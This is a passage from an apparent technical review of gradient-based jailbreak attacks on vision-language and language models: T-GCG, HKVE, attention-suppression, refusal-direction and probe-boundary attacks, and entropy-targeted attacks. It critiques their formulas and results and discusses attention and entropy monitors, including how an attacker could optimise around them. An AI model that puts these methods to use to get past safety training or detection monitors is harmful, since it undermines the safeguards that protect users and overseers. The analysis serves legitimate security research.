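A common schedule multiplies the temperature by a fixed factor each round, so the search gradually becomes greedy. *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) uses this schedule for language-model agents that optimise other systems. Under suitable conditions, cooling slowly enough eventually leads to the best solution, but *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that a finite run has no such guarantee. To escape local optima, the search has to spend time on some candidates that lead to no improvement.

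Plain PGD already accepts every worse image, so annealing would make it stricter. Annealing also needs some source of variation, because if an attack rejects an image step and changes neither the batch nor the step size, the next step will produce the same image. Annealing can still accept that image on a later random draw, whereas a fixed rule would reject it every time.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests T-GCG, a version of GCG that can take a candidate other than the best one. T-GCG draws the next suffix at random from the batch, with a probability proportional to $\exp(-\Delta_b/T)$, where $\Delta_b$ is the gap between candidate $b$ and the best candidate. Ordinary annealing instead compares a candidate with the current solution.

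In the better setting, the temperature is 0.005 times the loss. At a loss of 2.0, the temperature is 0.01, so a candidate whose loss is 0.01 higher than the best is 37% as likely to be chosen, and one whose loss is 0.05 higher is 0.7% as likely. Because the temperature falls only when the loss does, a search stuck at a high loss keeps exploring.

On LLaMA-3.2-1B, with 200 steps of 100 candidates, T-GCG succeeded 73.6% of the time and plain GCG 68.7%, counting any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. With GPT-4o as the judge, T-GCG scored 37.8% and GCG 39.9%. Standard deviations over repeated runs were between three and five points, so the second difference could easily be noise. Doubling the temperature lowered the two T-GCG rates to 66.9% and 31.8%. T-GCG also draws its shortlist of tokens at random, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of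 the acceptance rule. The results give little reason to think that greedy selection held GCG back on this model.

### HKVE and balanced attention

All these rules depend on a step's loss. If a lower loss doesn't reliably lead to more harmful answers, a different signal might be a better basis for choosing steps. *Making Every Step Effective* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a signal for VLMs in an attack called Hierarchical Key-Value Equalization (HKVE). Some of the same researchers also worked on MLAI.

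HKVE relies on attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others in each layer of a language model. Hao and colleagues divide an adversarial image into information patches, which carry the harmful content, and prompt patches, which help to get past the model's refusals. They argue that too much attention to the information patches makes the model detect the harmful content and refuse, while too much to the prompt patches makes it comply but give a useless answer. They report that attacks on three VLMs succeeded most often when attention to the two kinds of patch was balanced.

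This would account for both kinds of failure described earlier, replies that never start and replies that start and then fail. But Hao and colleagues don't explain how they decide which patch belongs to which kind. An optimised image has small changes everywhere, and the method doesn't assign different roles to different patches.

HKVE measures the standard deviation of the attention scores over tokens, so a lower value means that attention is more even, not that it is balanced between the two kinds. Suppose an image has ten patches and only one carries the harmful content. Perfectly even attention gives that patch 10% of the total. Giving it 50% would balance the two kinds but make the standard deviation much larger. Even attention is also balanced only when both kinds have about the same number of patches.

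The definition of an attention score is also unclear. The printed formula sums the outputs of a layer's attention heads, which gives a vector for each token rather than a single weight. Computing a standard deviation requires turning that vector into one number, and the formula doesn't show how.

HKVE checks only the first two layers, because Hao and colleagues found most "dense vision sink heads" there. In these heads, at least 15% of the image tokens receive an average attention above 0.0015 from other image tokens. But LLaVA-1.5 represents a picture with 576 image tokens, so perfectly even attention would give each about 0.0017, and the count may simply pick out heads that spread their attention widely. The pattern was also similar for ordinary and adversarial images, so it doesn't identify the layers that determine whether a jailbreak works. A test on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA gives better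 support for checking two layers, since success came close to its maximum with two and didn't improve with more.

### What the update formula does

At each step, HKVE computes a proposed image by gradient descent and measures the spread in layers 1 and 2 before and after. It then mixes the old and proposed images:

$$x^{(k+1)} = (1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\,x^{(k)} + (\lambda_1+\lambda_2)\,x^{\text{prop}}$$

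In the preprint of March 2025, the weight for layer $j$ is

$$\lambda_j = \begin{cases}\beta_j & \text{if the spread in layer } j \text{ falls}\\ 1-\beta_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \beta_1+\beta_2=1$$

with $\beta_1 = 0.45$ and $\beta_2 = 0.55$. The proposed image is $x^{(k)} - \eta\nabla L$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Write $w$ for $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, and the update becomes

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - w\,\eta\,\nabla L(x^{(k)})$$

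So the attention test never changes the direction of a step, only its length. In the version that Hao and colleagues published in November 2025, $\lambda_j$ is zero when the spread in layer $j$ doesn't fall. This changes the total weight $w$ in three of the four cases:

| Where the spread falls | Weight in the preprint | Weight in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
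| Layer 1 only | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Layer 2 only | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Neither layer | 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.00 | 0 |

The rule, as printed in the preprint, never rejects a step. It gives the same full weight to a step that makes attention less even in both layers as to one that makes it more even in both. With $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ at 0.5, every weight is 1 and the method is plain gradient descent. A weight of 1.1 moves the image past the proposed image, so a pixel near its limit can exceed the perturbation budget unless the attack clips it again.

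As published, the rule would stop the search for good the first time the spread failed to fall in either layer. The printed loss sums over all target responses, so it is the same function at every step. After a complete rejection, the unchanged image gives the same gradient and therefore the same proposal, which the rule rejects again. Hao and colleagues probably draw random batches, as Qi and colleagues do, or vary something else that the formulas omit.

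The published rule also doesn't ensure that every step helps. In mixed cases, where a step makes attention less even in only one of the two layers, the rule accepts about half of the step without measuring the spread at the shortened step.

The two versions report the same success rates to the second decimal place, the same times and the same best values of $\beta$. A real change to the rule would almost certainly have changed some of these numbers, so either nobody reran the experiments or the preprint's formula was a misprint. A misprint is more likely, because the preprint's text describes reducing a layer's contribution when its spread doesn't fall, but its formula raises layer 1's contribution from 0.45 to 0.55.

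The interpretation of another test also depends on which formula is correct. Hao and colleagues varied $\beta_1$ from 0.05 to 0.95 on MiniGPT-4. Success was highest at 0.45 and dropped more as the weight on layer 2 fell. If the preprint's formula were correct, the best setting would be nearly the same as plain gradient descent, with steps only 10% longer or shorter in the mixed cases, which would suggest that the rule contributes very little. Under the published formula, no value of $\beta$ turns the rule off, so the test can't measure its contribution.

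Hao and colleagues take the drop at low $\beta_2$ as evidence that layer 2 is especially important, but it could also come from shorter steps. Suppose the spread falls in both layers in 25% of steps, in layer 2 alone in 40%, in layer 1 alone in 10%, and in neither in 25%. Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.05 would then cut the average weight from 0.635 to 0.365, and the search would cover much less ground in the same number of steps. Hao and colleagues don't report how often each case occurred.

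### Results

The main comparison uses 13 categories of request from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful requests for VLMs, with an automated judge. The baselines are the visual attack of Qi and colleagues and the combined image and text attack of Ying and colleagues:

| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.57% | 39.59% | 33.70% |
| Qi and colleagues | 41.80% | 57.03% | 42.56% |
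| Ying and colleagues | 54.65% | 64.83% | 54.57% |
| HKVE | 75.08% | 85.84% | 81.00% |

The 13 category scores for HKVE on MiniGPT-4 average 75.85%, which differs too little from the reported average to matter. The overall averages understate the improvement on requests that the models usually refuse, because in five categories, including legal opinions and financial advice, every model gave answers that counted as harmful at least 67% of the time without any attack. In the other eight, MiniGPT-4 averaged 5.3% without an attack, 14.6% with the attack of Qi and colleagues, and 63.9% with HKVE, a gap too large for noise to explain.

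HKVE's success rate also levelled off sooner, after about 1,500 steps, compared with 3,500 to 4,000 for the baseline of Qi and colleagues. HKVE took 6.33% longer than the baseline to run 1,000 steps, which is plausible because its check needs only the image encoder and two layers of the language model. It still took 60.13% less time to level off, assuming 4,000 steps for the baseline. With 3,500 steps, the saving would be about 54%.

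### What else could explain them

HKVE did better after 500 steps than the baseline did after 4,000. If the acceptance rule helped mainly by protecting the search from bad steps, HKVE's advantage should build up over time. An advantage this large this early could also come from a different starting point or an easier objective.

Hao and colleagues don't specify the starting picture. Their description of information patches suggests that it contained harmful content, whereas Qi and colleagues start from a panda or noise. Pictures with harmful content can be effective without any optimisation. In another comparison, pictures related to the request, with part of the request written out as text, succeeded 46.36% of the time on MiniGPT-4, more than the 41.80% for the optimised panda. However, one of the sample replies to HKVE describes a tiger, so at least some runs may have started from an ordinary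 photograph. In that case it's hard to see which patches held the harmful information.

Results with smaller budgets also suggest that the set-up explains part of HKVE's success. At 4/255, an eighth of the usual budget, HKVE still succeeded 59.39% of the time on MiniGPT-4. Bailey and colleagues found that small changes can be powerful, but a test at a budget of zero would show how much of HKVE's success came from the starting picture. At larger budgets, success on LLaVA fell from 85.84% at 32/255 to 78.90% at 128/255. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar fall when they removed the limit.

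HKVE also uses a different objective from Qi and colleagues. Its loss includes the harmful request, which theirs omits, and its targets include compliant openings such as "Sure!". Both changes bring the optimisation closer to the test. The printed loss contains a single request, so HKVE may optimise a separate image for each request, which is easier than finding one universal image.

The published rule also shortens steps. If the four cases were equally common, the average weight would be 0.5. Shorter steps would improve a search that oscillates because its steps are too long, even if attention played no role. Hao and colleagues don't report the step size or compare HKVE with shorter fixed steps, and none of their tests clearly removes only the acceptance rule.

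### An experiment that would decide

A controlled comparison would run the published HKVE rule alongside four variants. All five would use the same starting pictures, requests, target responses, budget, number of steps and basic step size. They would also draw the same random batches, so that the search could continue after a rejection.

| Variant | How it sets the weight of each step | What it means if it does as well as HKVE |
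|---|---|---|
| Full steps | Always 1 | The gain comes from the starting picture or the objective |
| Shorter steps | Always HKVE's average weight | The gain comes from the step size |
| Shuffled weights | HKVE's recorded weights in random order | Varying or skipping steps helps, whichever steps they are |
| Reversed test | Favours steps that make attention less even | More even attention isn't what helps |

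The shuffled variant is the most important control because it uses the same weights as HKVE, including the same number of rejections, and removes only their connection to attention. If Hao and colleagues are right, HKVE should clearly beat the shuffled variant, and the reversed variant should do worse than both. Each variant would need several random seeds, because success on hundreds of requests can depend on one universal image that happened to turn out well.

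Even if HKVE won, that would only show that the spread of attention helps to select good steps. To test whether balance is the reason, an experimenter would have to decide in advance which patches are information patches and which are prompt patches, for instance by confining the harmful content to one part of the picture. They would then have to vary how much attention each part gets while keeping the loss equal.

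## Steering the search by attention, hidden states and entropy

HKVE uses attention only to set the length of a step. An attack can also change the step's direction by adding an internal signal to the loss. Attention weights, hidden states and the spread of the model's predictions all depend smoothly on the pixels, so the usual backward pass can compute their gradients.

A signal based on attention, hidden states or entropy may rise as attacks start to work without being the reason they succeed. It's better evidence of a causal role if adding the signal to the loss produces more successes, although the new image will also differ from the old one in other ways. The strongest test is to change the signal inside the model while keeping the image the same.

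### Attention to the start of the prompt

In *Seeing No Evil*, Li and colleagues measure how a reply's attention divides between the image and the prompt's prefix. The prefix is the text before the image: a system prompt, if there is one, and role markers such as "USER:". They average attention over all heads in the last six layers. With $A_{\text{pre}}$ for the share of attention that goes to the prefix and $A_{\text{img}}$ for the share that goes to the image, the attack minimises

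$$L = L_{\text{target}} + \alpha A_{\text{pre}} - \beta A_{\text{img}}$$

with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 5$. They call the second term suppression and the third anchoring. Because of teacher forcing, both shares describe the attention of the target response's tokens, not of a reply that the model wrote itself.

On Qwen-VL, this attack succeeded on 94.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 68.8% for the attack of Qi and colleagues. Both ran for 2,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues originally used 5,000, so their attack may not have finished optimizing.

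### What gradient conflict measures

To explain why the ordinary attack is slower, Li and colleagues compute two gradients at each step, $g_T$ for the target loss and $g_A$ for prefix attention. They count a severe conflict when the gradients' cosine similarity is below −0.5, which happened in 20% of steps with the ordinary attack and 11% with theirs. They conclude that the model's safety mechanism counteracts the attack and makes it stall.

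The formulas don't support this explanation. The ordinary attack follows $g_T$ alone, so $g_A$ can't slow it down. Suppose $g_T = (1, 0)$ and $g_A = (-0.8, 0.6)$, which gives a cosine of −0.8. The attack moves along (−1, 0) whatever the value of $g_A$. Any resistance from the model's safety training is already part of $g_T$, because the target loss comes from the whole model.

A negative cosine is also a problem, because it means that a small step that lowers prefix attention raises the target loss. If attention to the prefix were what kept the target response improbable, such a step should usually lower the loss.

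Adding $g_A$ to the update can create a conflict that the ordinary attack doesn't have. In the example, with a weight of 10 on prefix attention and no anchoring, the combined gradient is (−7, 6), and a step against it raises the target loss.

Oscillation could also cause negative cosines. In the earlier valley example, the target gradient almost reverses at every step. If the attention gradient always pointed along (1, 1), its cosine with the target gradient would alternate between 0.98 and −0.98. Half of all steps would count as severe conflicts, even though attention played no part in the loss. Repeating the measurement with shorter steps would help test whether oscillation is the cause. The two gradients still seem related, since unrelated gradients over hundreds of thousands of pixel values would nearly always have a cosine close to zero.

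Gradient conflict is a real obstacle when both gradients enter the update. Huang and colleagues study attacks that turn a target text into a generated picture and then push the adversarial image towards that picture. The generator adds details that have nothing to do with the text, so the picture can pull the image away from the text's meaning. Their method removes the opposing part of the image gradient. A standard way to do this, when $g \cdot t$ is negative, is

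$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t$$

where $g$ is the image gradient and $t$ the text gradient. With the two vectors from the example, $g'$ is (0.36, 0.48), which is at right angles to $t$. The step no longer works against the text, but it makes only 36% as much progress towards the picture.

### Which attention term does the work

Even if conflict doesn't explain the stall, the attention terms might still help. Li and colleagues tested them on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 32/255 and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table gives average success over four sets of requests, from an ablation and from a separate search over weights:

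| Weight on suppression | Weight on anchoring | Ablation | Weight search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.4% | 65.2% |
| 10 | 0 | 69.6% | 67.8% |
| 0 | 5 | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| 0 | 10 | not tested | 81.2% |

In the ablation, the two terms together add 20.5 points, about twice the sum of their separate gains. Li and colleagues suggest that suppression frees attention and anchoring directs it to the image. But in the weight search, anchoring alone with a weight of 10 did almost as well as both terms, so the attack evidently doesn't need a separate term for the prefix. Prefix attention may still have fallen in that run, because attention shares sum to one and any increase for the image reduces the share left for other tokens.

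Small differences in the table mean little. The full method had a success rate of 80.9%, but what appear to be the same settings gave 72.7% in a comparison of layers. Success also fell from 72.9% at a budget of 16/255 to 64.9% at 20/255, although the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. Chance differences between runs could therefore explain the gain from suppression alone, but probably not a gain of 17 to 20 points.

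The paper's attention measurements are inconsistent. The prefix received 34.2% of the reply's attention with an ordinary image and 6.1% with the full attack. For the attack of Qi and colleagues, the paper gives a share of 60.1% but also describes it as a fall of 12.9%, which would leave 29.8%. The 60.1% is probably the mistake, because going from 29.8% to 6.1% is a cut of 80%, which matches the paper's text. Either way, this attack succeeded on 56.5% of requests while the prefix kept most of its attention or gained more, so a jailbreak doesn't require strongly suppressing attention to the prefix.

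Li and colleagues say their images cause "safety blindness", meaning that the model fails to attend to its safety instructions. However, they acknowledge that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL rely mainly on role markers rather than explicit safety instructions. Attention to those markers might still help keep the model in the role of a well-behaved assistant, but that's a different mechanism from attending to such instructions.

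### Putting the attention back

The best evidence comes from an intervention on Qwen-VL. Li and colleagues kept the adversarial image fixed and added a constant $b$ to the raw attention scores of the prefix tokens. This multiplies each token's weight by $e^b$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If the prefix had a share $a$, its new share is

$$a' = \frac{a\,e^b}{a\,e^b + 1 - a}$$

The middle column below applies this formula to a starting share of 6%, roughly what the attack left on LLaVA. The success rates are for 50 AdvBench requests on Qwen-VL:

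| Added constant $b$ | Estimated prefix share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 84% |
| 2.0 | 32% | 26% |

The results at 0.5 and 1.0 differ by only four requests, which could easily be due to chance. If Qwen-VL's attention shares resemble LLaVA's, only the largest constant brings prefix attention close to its normal level, which would explain why the smaller ones had so little effect.

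The fall from 88% to 26% is too large to be noise, and the images didn't change, so their effect depends on the pattern of attention that the intervention disrupts. But Li and colleagues had optimised these images to produce that pattern, and images from other attacks might work differently. Applying the same constant to images made by Qi and colleagues' attack would test this.

It's also unclear which part of the change stopped the attack. If the prefix share rises from 6% to 32%, everything else, including the adversarial image, loses about 28% of the attention it received. Directly reducing attention to the image by that amount might stop the attack too. At $b = 2$ the replies also became shorter, and a model that answers badly will produce fewer harmful answers for that reason alone. Running harmless requests with the same constant would show how much of the drop in harmful answers comes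 from general damage to the model.

### Late layers, early layers and text attacks

HKVE's explanation is about how evenly attention is spread within the image in layers 1 and 2, while Li and colleagues' is about how attention is divided between the prefix and the image in the last layers. Both can be true, because how an early layer divides attention among image tokens doesn't determine the image's total share in a late layer. Even within one layer, attention could be spread evenly across LLaVA's 576 image tokens whether they received 9% or 47% of the total.

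The two methods would be harder to combine in the same layer. HKVE measures evenness by the standard deviation, which becomes five times as high if every image token receives five times as much attention. HKVE would treat that as a bad step, whereas anchoring rewards it.

Neither group's experiments rule out the other's explanation. Li and colleagues call late-layer intervention "necessary and sufficient", but they varied only how many of the last layers to include, from one (54.6%) to eight (79.4%). They would need to try early layers to show that late ones are necessary. If prefix attention in late layers is decisive for jailbreaks in general, successful HKVE images should lower it too, which would be easy to measure.

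Text attacks offer some independent evidence. *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) studied last-layer attention from the target's tokens to the adversarial suffix. During GCG runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, this attention rose along with the success rate, while attention to the system prompt and the request tended to fall. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because anything that grows with the number of steps would also correlate with the success rate.

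They then added the suffix's average attention to the objective, so it affects both which tokens GCG shortlists and which swap it keeps. Across seven models and 100 requests, the average success rate rose from 64.3% to 70.6%, as judged by GPT-4. Gains ranged from 1 to 12 points per model. Several of these could be chance, but all seven models improved.

The extra term seems to help most with replies that start to comply but then fail. On two Gemma models, the success rate based on the absence of refusal phrases was higher than the rate based on GPT-4's verdicts by 23.5 points for plain GCG and 15.5 points for AttnGCG. With AttnGCG, more of the replies that avoided a refusal also answered the request. This result comes from changing the objective, not from editing attention while the suffix stays the same.

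### Refusal directions and learned boundaries

Attention determines where information goes, while hidden states contain the information itself, some of which appears to be about whether to refuse. Li and colleagues chose late layers partly because Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing certain directions from hidden states stops language models from refusing.

A simple way to find such a direction is to average a model's hidden states over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract. If $r$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from a hidden state $h$ gives

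$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (1, 0)$, removing the component of $h$ along $r$ leaves (0, 4). This is an intervention because the request stays the same and only the hidden state changes, but it requires control over the running model. An image attack can instead add $h \cdot r$ to its loss and try to lower that term by changing the pixels, but those changes may not move the hidden state far enough, or may also change other information.

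Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JailBound*, learn a boundary from examples and use it to guide a joint attack on image and text. In each layer that combines visual and textual information, they train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the hidden state whether an input is unsafe:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The boundary is where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, and the shortest way across it is along $v = w/\lVert w \rVert$. The attack aims to make the harmful input look safe by lowering the probe's probability of harm to 0.3, which corresponds to a score of about $-0.85$. If the score $w \cdot h + b$ is 3 and $w$ has length 2, the probability starts at 0.95 and the hidden state has to move by $(3 + 0.85)/2 = 1.92$.

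JailBound uses the average of these distances for every input. If the average is 1.92, an input with a score of 6 would end with a score of 2.15, and the probe would still give it a 90% probability of being unsafe. The attack could check the probe and stop once the probability is low enough, but it runs for a preset 100 to 150 steps. *Seeing No Evil* and AttnGCG also run for a preset number of steps rather than using their signals to decide when to stop.

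The boundary enters the loss through two terms, summed over layers. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the hidden state and $d$ the average distance:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert \Delta h + d\,v \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{geo}} = \left\lVert \frac{\Delta h}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert} - v \right\rVert^2$$

Another term limits the change to the image and keeps the text suffix fluent. The total loss contains no target response, so it doesn't reward one exact wording.

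As printed, the two boundary terms conflict. $L_{\text{align}}$ is lowest when the hidden state moves by $-d\,v$, which is where $L_{\text{geo}}$ reaches its maximum of 4. But in the ablation, the full loss reached 91.40%, while removing $L_{\text{align}}$ gave 82.67% and removing $L_{\text{geo}}$ gave 85.79%. If the terms worked against each other, removing one should have helped, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

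Song and colleagues report that their probes are 100% accurate in every layer. If they measured this on the training examples, it is weak evidence that the hidden states contain the relevant information, because their benchmark has 1,719 examples and hidden states typically contain several thousand numbers. With more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on unseen inputs would show that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

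The attack results are better evidence that the signal is useful:

| Model | No attack | Image only | Text only | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 73.11% | 82.04% | 80.43% | 94.38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.72% | 54.81% | 66.21% | 91.40% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57.70% | 73.96% | 82.13% | 97.19% |

Qwen2.5-VL is the most informative case because it refused most requests without an attack. Replacing $v$ with a random direction would show how much of the gain comes from the learned boundary rather than from just disturbing the hidden states.

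Crossing the boundary also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Without the term that limits changes to the input, success rose to 95.21%, but the average relevance of the answers fell from 4.67 to 3.48 out of 5. Xu and colleagues' success predictor carries the same risk.

### Entropy and the tokens where a reply can change course

If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the entropy of the model's prediction there is

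$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Two tokens with equal probabilities give an entropy of 0.69. If one has 99%, the entropy is 0.06.

Earlier attacks raised entropy at every position to make a VLM's output unreliable. He, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Few Tokens Matter*, found that about 20% of tokens, those with high entropy, disproportionately influence how the reply continues. Attacking only those positions changed the meaning of the output about as much as attacking every position.

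This is partly expected from the arithmetic. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, an image can reverse their order by changing the difference between their log-probabilities by just over 0.12. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.005, the change must be about 5.3, roughly 45 times as large. Every later token depends on the words before it, so changing one word near the start can redirect the whole reply.

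*High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a revised version of the paper, reports that the attack turned 20% to 31% of harmless outputs into harmful ones, or 30.2% to 38.6% with its full method. The first version reported a higher range, 35% to 49%. Both versions also report attack success of 93% to 95%. Since far fewer outputs were harmful, most of these successes must be outputs whose meaning changed without becoming harmful, so the rate isn't comparable with jailbreak success rates.

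He, Tian and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to refusals in *Break the Brake, Not the Wheel*. They found that refusals concentrate at high-entropy tokens, where other continuations already have substantial probability before any attack. Their method maximises entropy at these tokens and tries to keep the model's predictions stable elsewhere so that the rest of the answer remains coherent. They argue that using entropy instead of a fixed target response as the main objective helps the adversarial images transfer to other models.

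Raising entropy doesn't by itself favour compliance. Suppose a refusal has a probability of 0.7 and two compliant openings have 0.2 and 0.1. Flattening these to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 makes a refusal less likely if the model samples its reply, but with greedy decoding it still refuses every time. To succeed under greedy decoding, the image must also make a compliant opening the most likely, which the entropy term doesn't directly reward.

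Studies of ordinary visual reasoning support part of this account. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports that over 70% of the words that mark a turn in the reasoning have high entropy, and that hallucinations mostly begin at such points. This is a correlation, and hard questions may cause both the uncertainty and the errors. *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) uses adversarial images in training and leaves out the lowest-entropy tokens because changing the image has little effect on them.

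But high entropy doesn't mean that a token depends heavily on the image. *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared hidden states with and without the image. The states changed less at high-entropy tokens than at tokens for visible things such as shapes and positions. The two findings are compatible, because a small change is enough to reverse a near tie between candidate tokens. Together they suggest that an attack should look for positions where entropy is high and the image also has some influence.

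Arokiaraj and colleagues believe that no image within the budget can change the prediction at one token position in their test, but they base this on the doubtful rank measurement discussed earlier.

### Using the same signals for defence

A defender can monitor these signals or try to restore them. Li and colleagues tested a monitor that flags inputs whose ratio of prefix attention to image attention is below 0.15. It detected few of their attacks on Qwen-VL, which is surprising if those attacks cut prefix attention by 80%.

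The monitor may have missed the attack because it averages over all 32 layers, while the attack targets only the last six. On LLaVA, the reported percentage changes imply that the attack left 6% of attention on the prefix and raised the image's share from 9% to about 47%. The prefix-to-image ratio in the last six layers would then be 0.13, low enough to trigger the monitor. If the other 26 layers stayed normal, averaging over all layers would give a ratio of 1.8, which is below the normal 3.8 but far above the threshold. Monitoring only the last layers might therefore work better against this attack, though not against one that leaves prefix attention mostly intact.

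Adding attention back to the prefix is the same intervention as in the test above, so it has the same side effects. Even at the strongest setting, 26% of the attacks succeeded, and those images weren't optimised against the defence. An attacker who knew about the added constant could include it in the forward pass and search for an image that works despite it.

Entropy is a less consistent warning sign. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) rejects text prompts when the model's entropy exceeds a threshold set separately for each dataset. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), also on text models, found that the average entropy over a prompt is a poor indicator of whether it is a jailbreak, and that the way entropy changes from token to token is more informative.

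Image attacks can lower or raise entropy, depending on their objective. An attack that forces a target response concentrates probability on each target token, which lowers entropy along that response. An entropy-maximising attack raises entropy at the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. A detector that flags only high entropy would therefore miss the first kind of attack.

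## Why an image that works on one model fails on another

The loss, attention scores and entropy that guide these searches all come from the attacked model. An attacker without access to its weights has to optimise the image on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. The first large test on VLMs found almost no transfer. There was some reason in 2024 to expect otherwise, because adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and the text suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised on open language models also worked on closed ones.

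### Over 40 models, almost no transfer

In that test, Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. Most of the models belonged to Prismatic, a suite that combines different encoders and language models, so they could check whether images transferred better between models that shared an encoder or a language model. They optimised universal images of 512 by 512 pixels for 50,000 steps and gave no perturbation budget. Claude 3 Opus rated the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking). They rescaled these ratings to 0% to 100%, so a score of 87.5% is an average rating of 4.5, not an attack success rate.

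In an experiment that attacked 30 models one at a time, every attack succeeded within 500 steps, even when the language model had been safety-trained. The resulting images had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared an encoder or a language model with the attacked model. Changing the starting image or the set of target responses made no difference to this result.

Optimising one image against several models at once does not necessarily make it work on other models, although it should favour whatever the models have in common. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked three ensembles of eight models each. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble but failed on every model outside it. Optimising against an ensemble took about as many steps as attacking a single model and ended at the same loss.

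They suggest that attacks fail to transfer because there are so many possible images. They count about $10^{2000000}$, compared with at most $10^{100}$ GCG suffixes. One image might therefore contain a separate solution for each of eight models and nothing that works on a ninth, which would explain why attacking eight models took no longer than attacking one. But image classifiers also have an enormous number of possible inputs, and attacks on them do transfer, so the number of possible images can't be the whole explanation.

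How much an ensemble helps should also depend on how similar the models' gradients are. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and the cosine between any two is $\rho$. The cosine between the average of $M$ gradients and the gradient of a new model is then

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt{1+(M-1)\rho}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.01, going from one model to eight raises this cosine from 0.01 to 0.027, and the image still makes hardly any progress on the new model. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure these cosines, but the exceptions they found fit this pattern, because ensembles helped only when the models were very similar.

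### Siblings and later checkpoints

The first exception involved four models that started from the same encoder, language model and random projector weights. One was trained on a standard dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus more data. An image optimised on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model. On the other three, it raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, roughly a third to three fifths of the increase on the first model.

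Images also transferred to later checkpoints of the attacked model, but less so as training went on. The attacked checkpoint had gone through its training data once. After three passes, the score was about 40% with the image and about 30% without an attack. The model's design and data hadn't changed, so further training alone removed most of the attack's effect.

The attack failed completely on one closely related model. That model's training began with an extra stage that adjusted only the projector, before the usual stage that adjusted the projector and language model together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this means the second stage started with a different projector. They suspect that how a model feeds image information into its language model largely determines whether an attack transfers.

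Schaeffer and colleagues took nine closely related models, chose one as the target, and attacked one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved with each increase, and with eight surrogates the score came close to its maximum, except on the model with the extra training stage. However, they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so an attacker can't use the result to predict which surrogates will work. The developer of a closed model is also unlikely to have published eight models this similar to it.

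Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute an earlier claim, made by Niu and colleagues in 2024, that images optimised on three versions of MiniGPT-4 worked on other open VLMs. Niu and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense, and didn't report how often the models complied without an attack. Their success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly the rate Schaeffer and colleagues found across their own models with no attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA one of the published example requests without any image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer as in the published example.

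### Two networks that compute the same function

In October 2025, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation, the list of numbers the model computes from that input. Models that learn similar tasks respond to inputs in similar ways, but they can store the same information in very different numbers. An attack on the input should therefore transfer to other models, while an attack on the representation should not, unless the models' representations happen to align. In their view, an image acts on a VLM like a change to its representation.

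Their proof uses a simple network that turns an input $x$ into $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and then takes a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network stores the same information in rotated form. Its representation is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its weights are $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is a rotation matrix. The two rotations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and an attack on one transfers perfectly to the other.

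Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to each network's representation instead. The first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. For example, suppose the first network has representation (3, 1) and weights (1, 0), and the second has the same numbers in reverse order, with representation (1, 3) and weights (0, 1). Both outputs are 3. Adding (2, 0) to both representations raises the first output to 5, but the second stays at 3 because its weight on the number that changed is 0.

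For a given length, the most effective $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then

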